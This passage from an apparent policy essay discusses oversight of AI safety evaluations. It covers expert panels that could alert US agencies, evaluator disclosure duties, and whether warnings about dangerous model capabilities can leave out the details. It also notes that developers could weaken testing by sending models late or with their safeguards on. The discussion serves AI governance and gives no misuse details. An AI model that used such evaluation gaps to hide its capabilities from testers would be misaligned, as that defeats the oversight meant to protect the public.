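The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. Nobody appears to have proposed the same power for experts advising CAISI or UK AISI. Anthropic's draft bill contains a loosely similar provision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developers could pay those evaluators. Hashim's main complaint in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) is that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

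An American panel would need a lower threshold than the EU's 31 votes, and its alerts would have to reach someone besides the managers who closed the file. One version would let any three members (an arbitrary number) send an alert to CAISSI and a congressional committee, and require a written answer within two weeks. Evaluators would also need a legal right to bring findings to the panel, a right that officials at the EU's AI Office lack.

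Such a panel could have helped the FDA's device reviewers, because the Special Counsel's review did not redo the scientific analysis. Independent experts might have shown much earlier whether the reviewers were right. Frequent false alarms would make the panel easy to ignore, but its members, unlike a newspaper's readers, could reject weak claims in private.

### Can a warning leave out the dangerous details?

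Every reform that lets evaluators disclose more information could help someone misuse that information. The usual reply is that an evaluator can warn people about a danger without explaining how to cause it. This is mostly true for the biological finding in the test case, because the warning leaves out the protocol.

Naming the model still helps an attacker somewhat. A novice can put the same question to ten public models but cannot tell a working protocol from a plausible wrong one. A government finding that one model's help works would save that person a lot of wasted effort. If the model runs on the company's servers, the developer can respond by strengthening its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so a public warning about one carries the same risk and achieves less.

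The separation is less reliable for cyber findings. Attackers who read that a model has found a serious flaw in a named piece of software know where to look, and they can use AI to search for it. The software's maintainers need the details first, and the public can be told after the flaw is repaired. The separation fails entirely when the capability itself is secret, as it might be in an NSA test.

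A warning without details is also hard to check. The best solution is to give the full evidence to an inspector general, a committee or an expert panel, and the short summary to the public. Under a duty to publish, an agency with specialists and time would decide what to redact, whereas an evaluator who goes to the press must decide alone. The risk of spreading dangerous details is therefore a good reason to prefer agency publication to leaks, but it does little to justify opposing both.

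### Would developers stop cooperating?

Where testing is voluntary, a reform that frightened developers could mean that evaluators find less. Without openly withdrawing, a developer could send its models later or with their safeguards switched on, and outsiders might never notice. UK AISI's continued access to new models is therefore encouraging, but it does not rule out that developers have delayed or limited that access.

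The objection is weakest where the law compels access, as it does in the EU. The SAFE AI Act would also compel access in the United States, though Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, agencies could reassure developers by giving them notice before publication and a chance to correct errors, but not a veto.

Developers that signed testing agreements in May 2026 accepted much of the risk they might complain about, because the agency's civil servants could already lawfully disclose some unclassified findings to the press.
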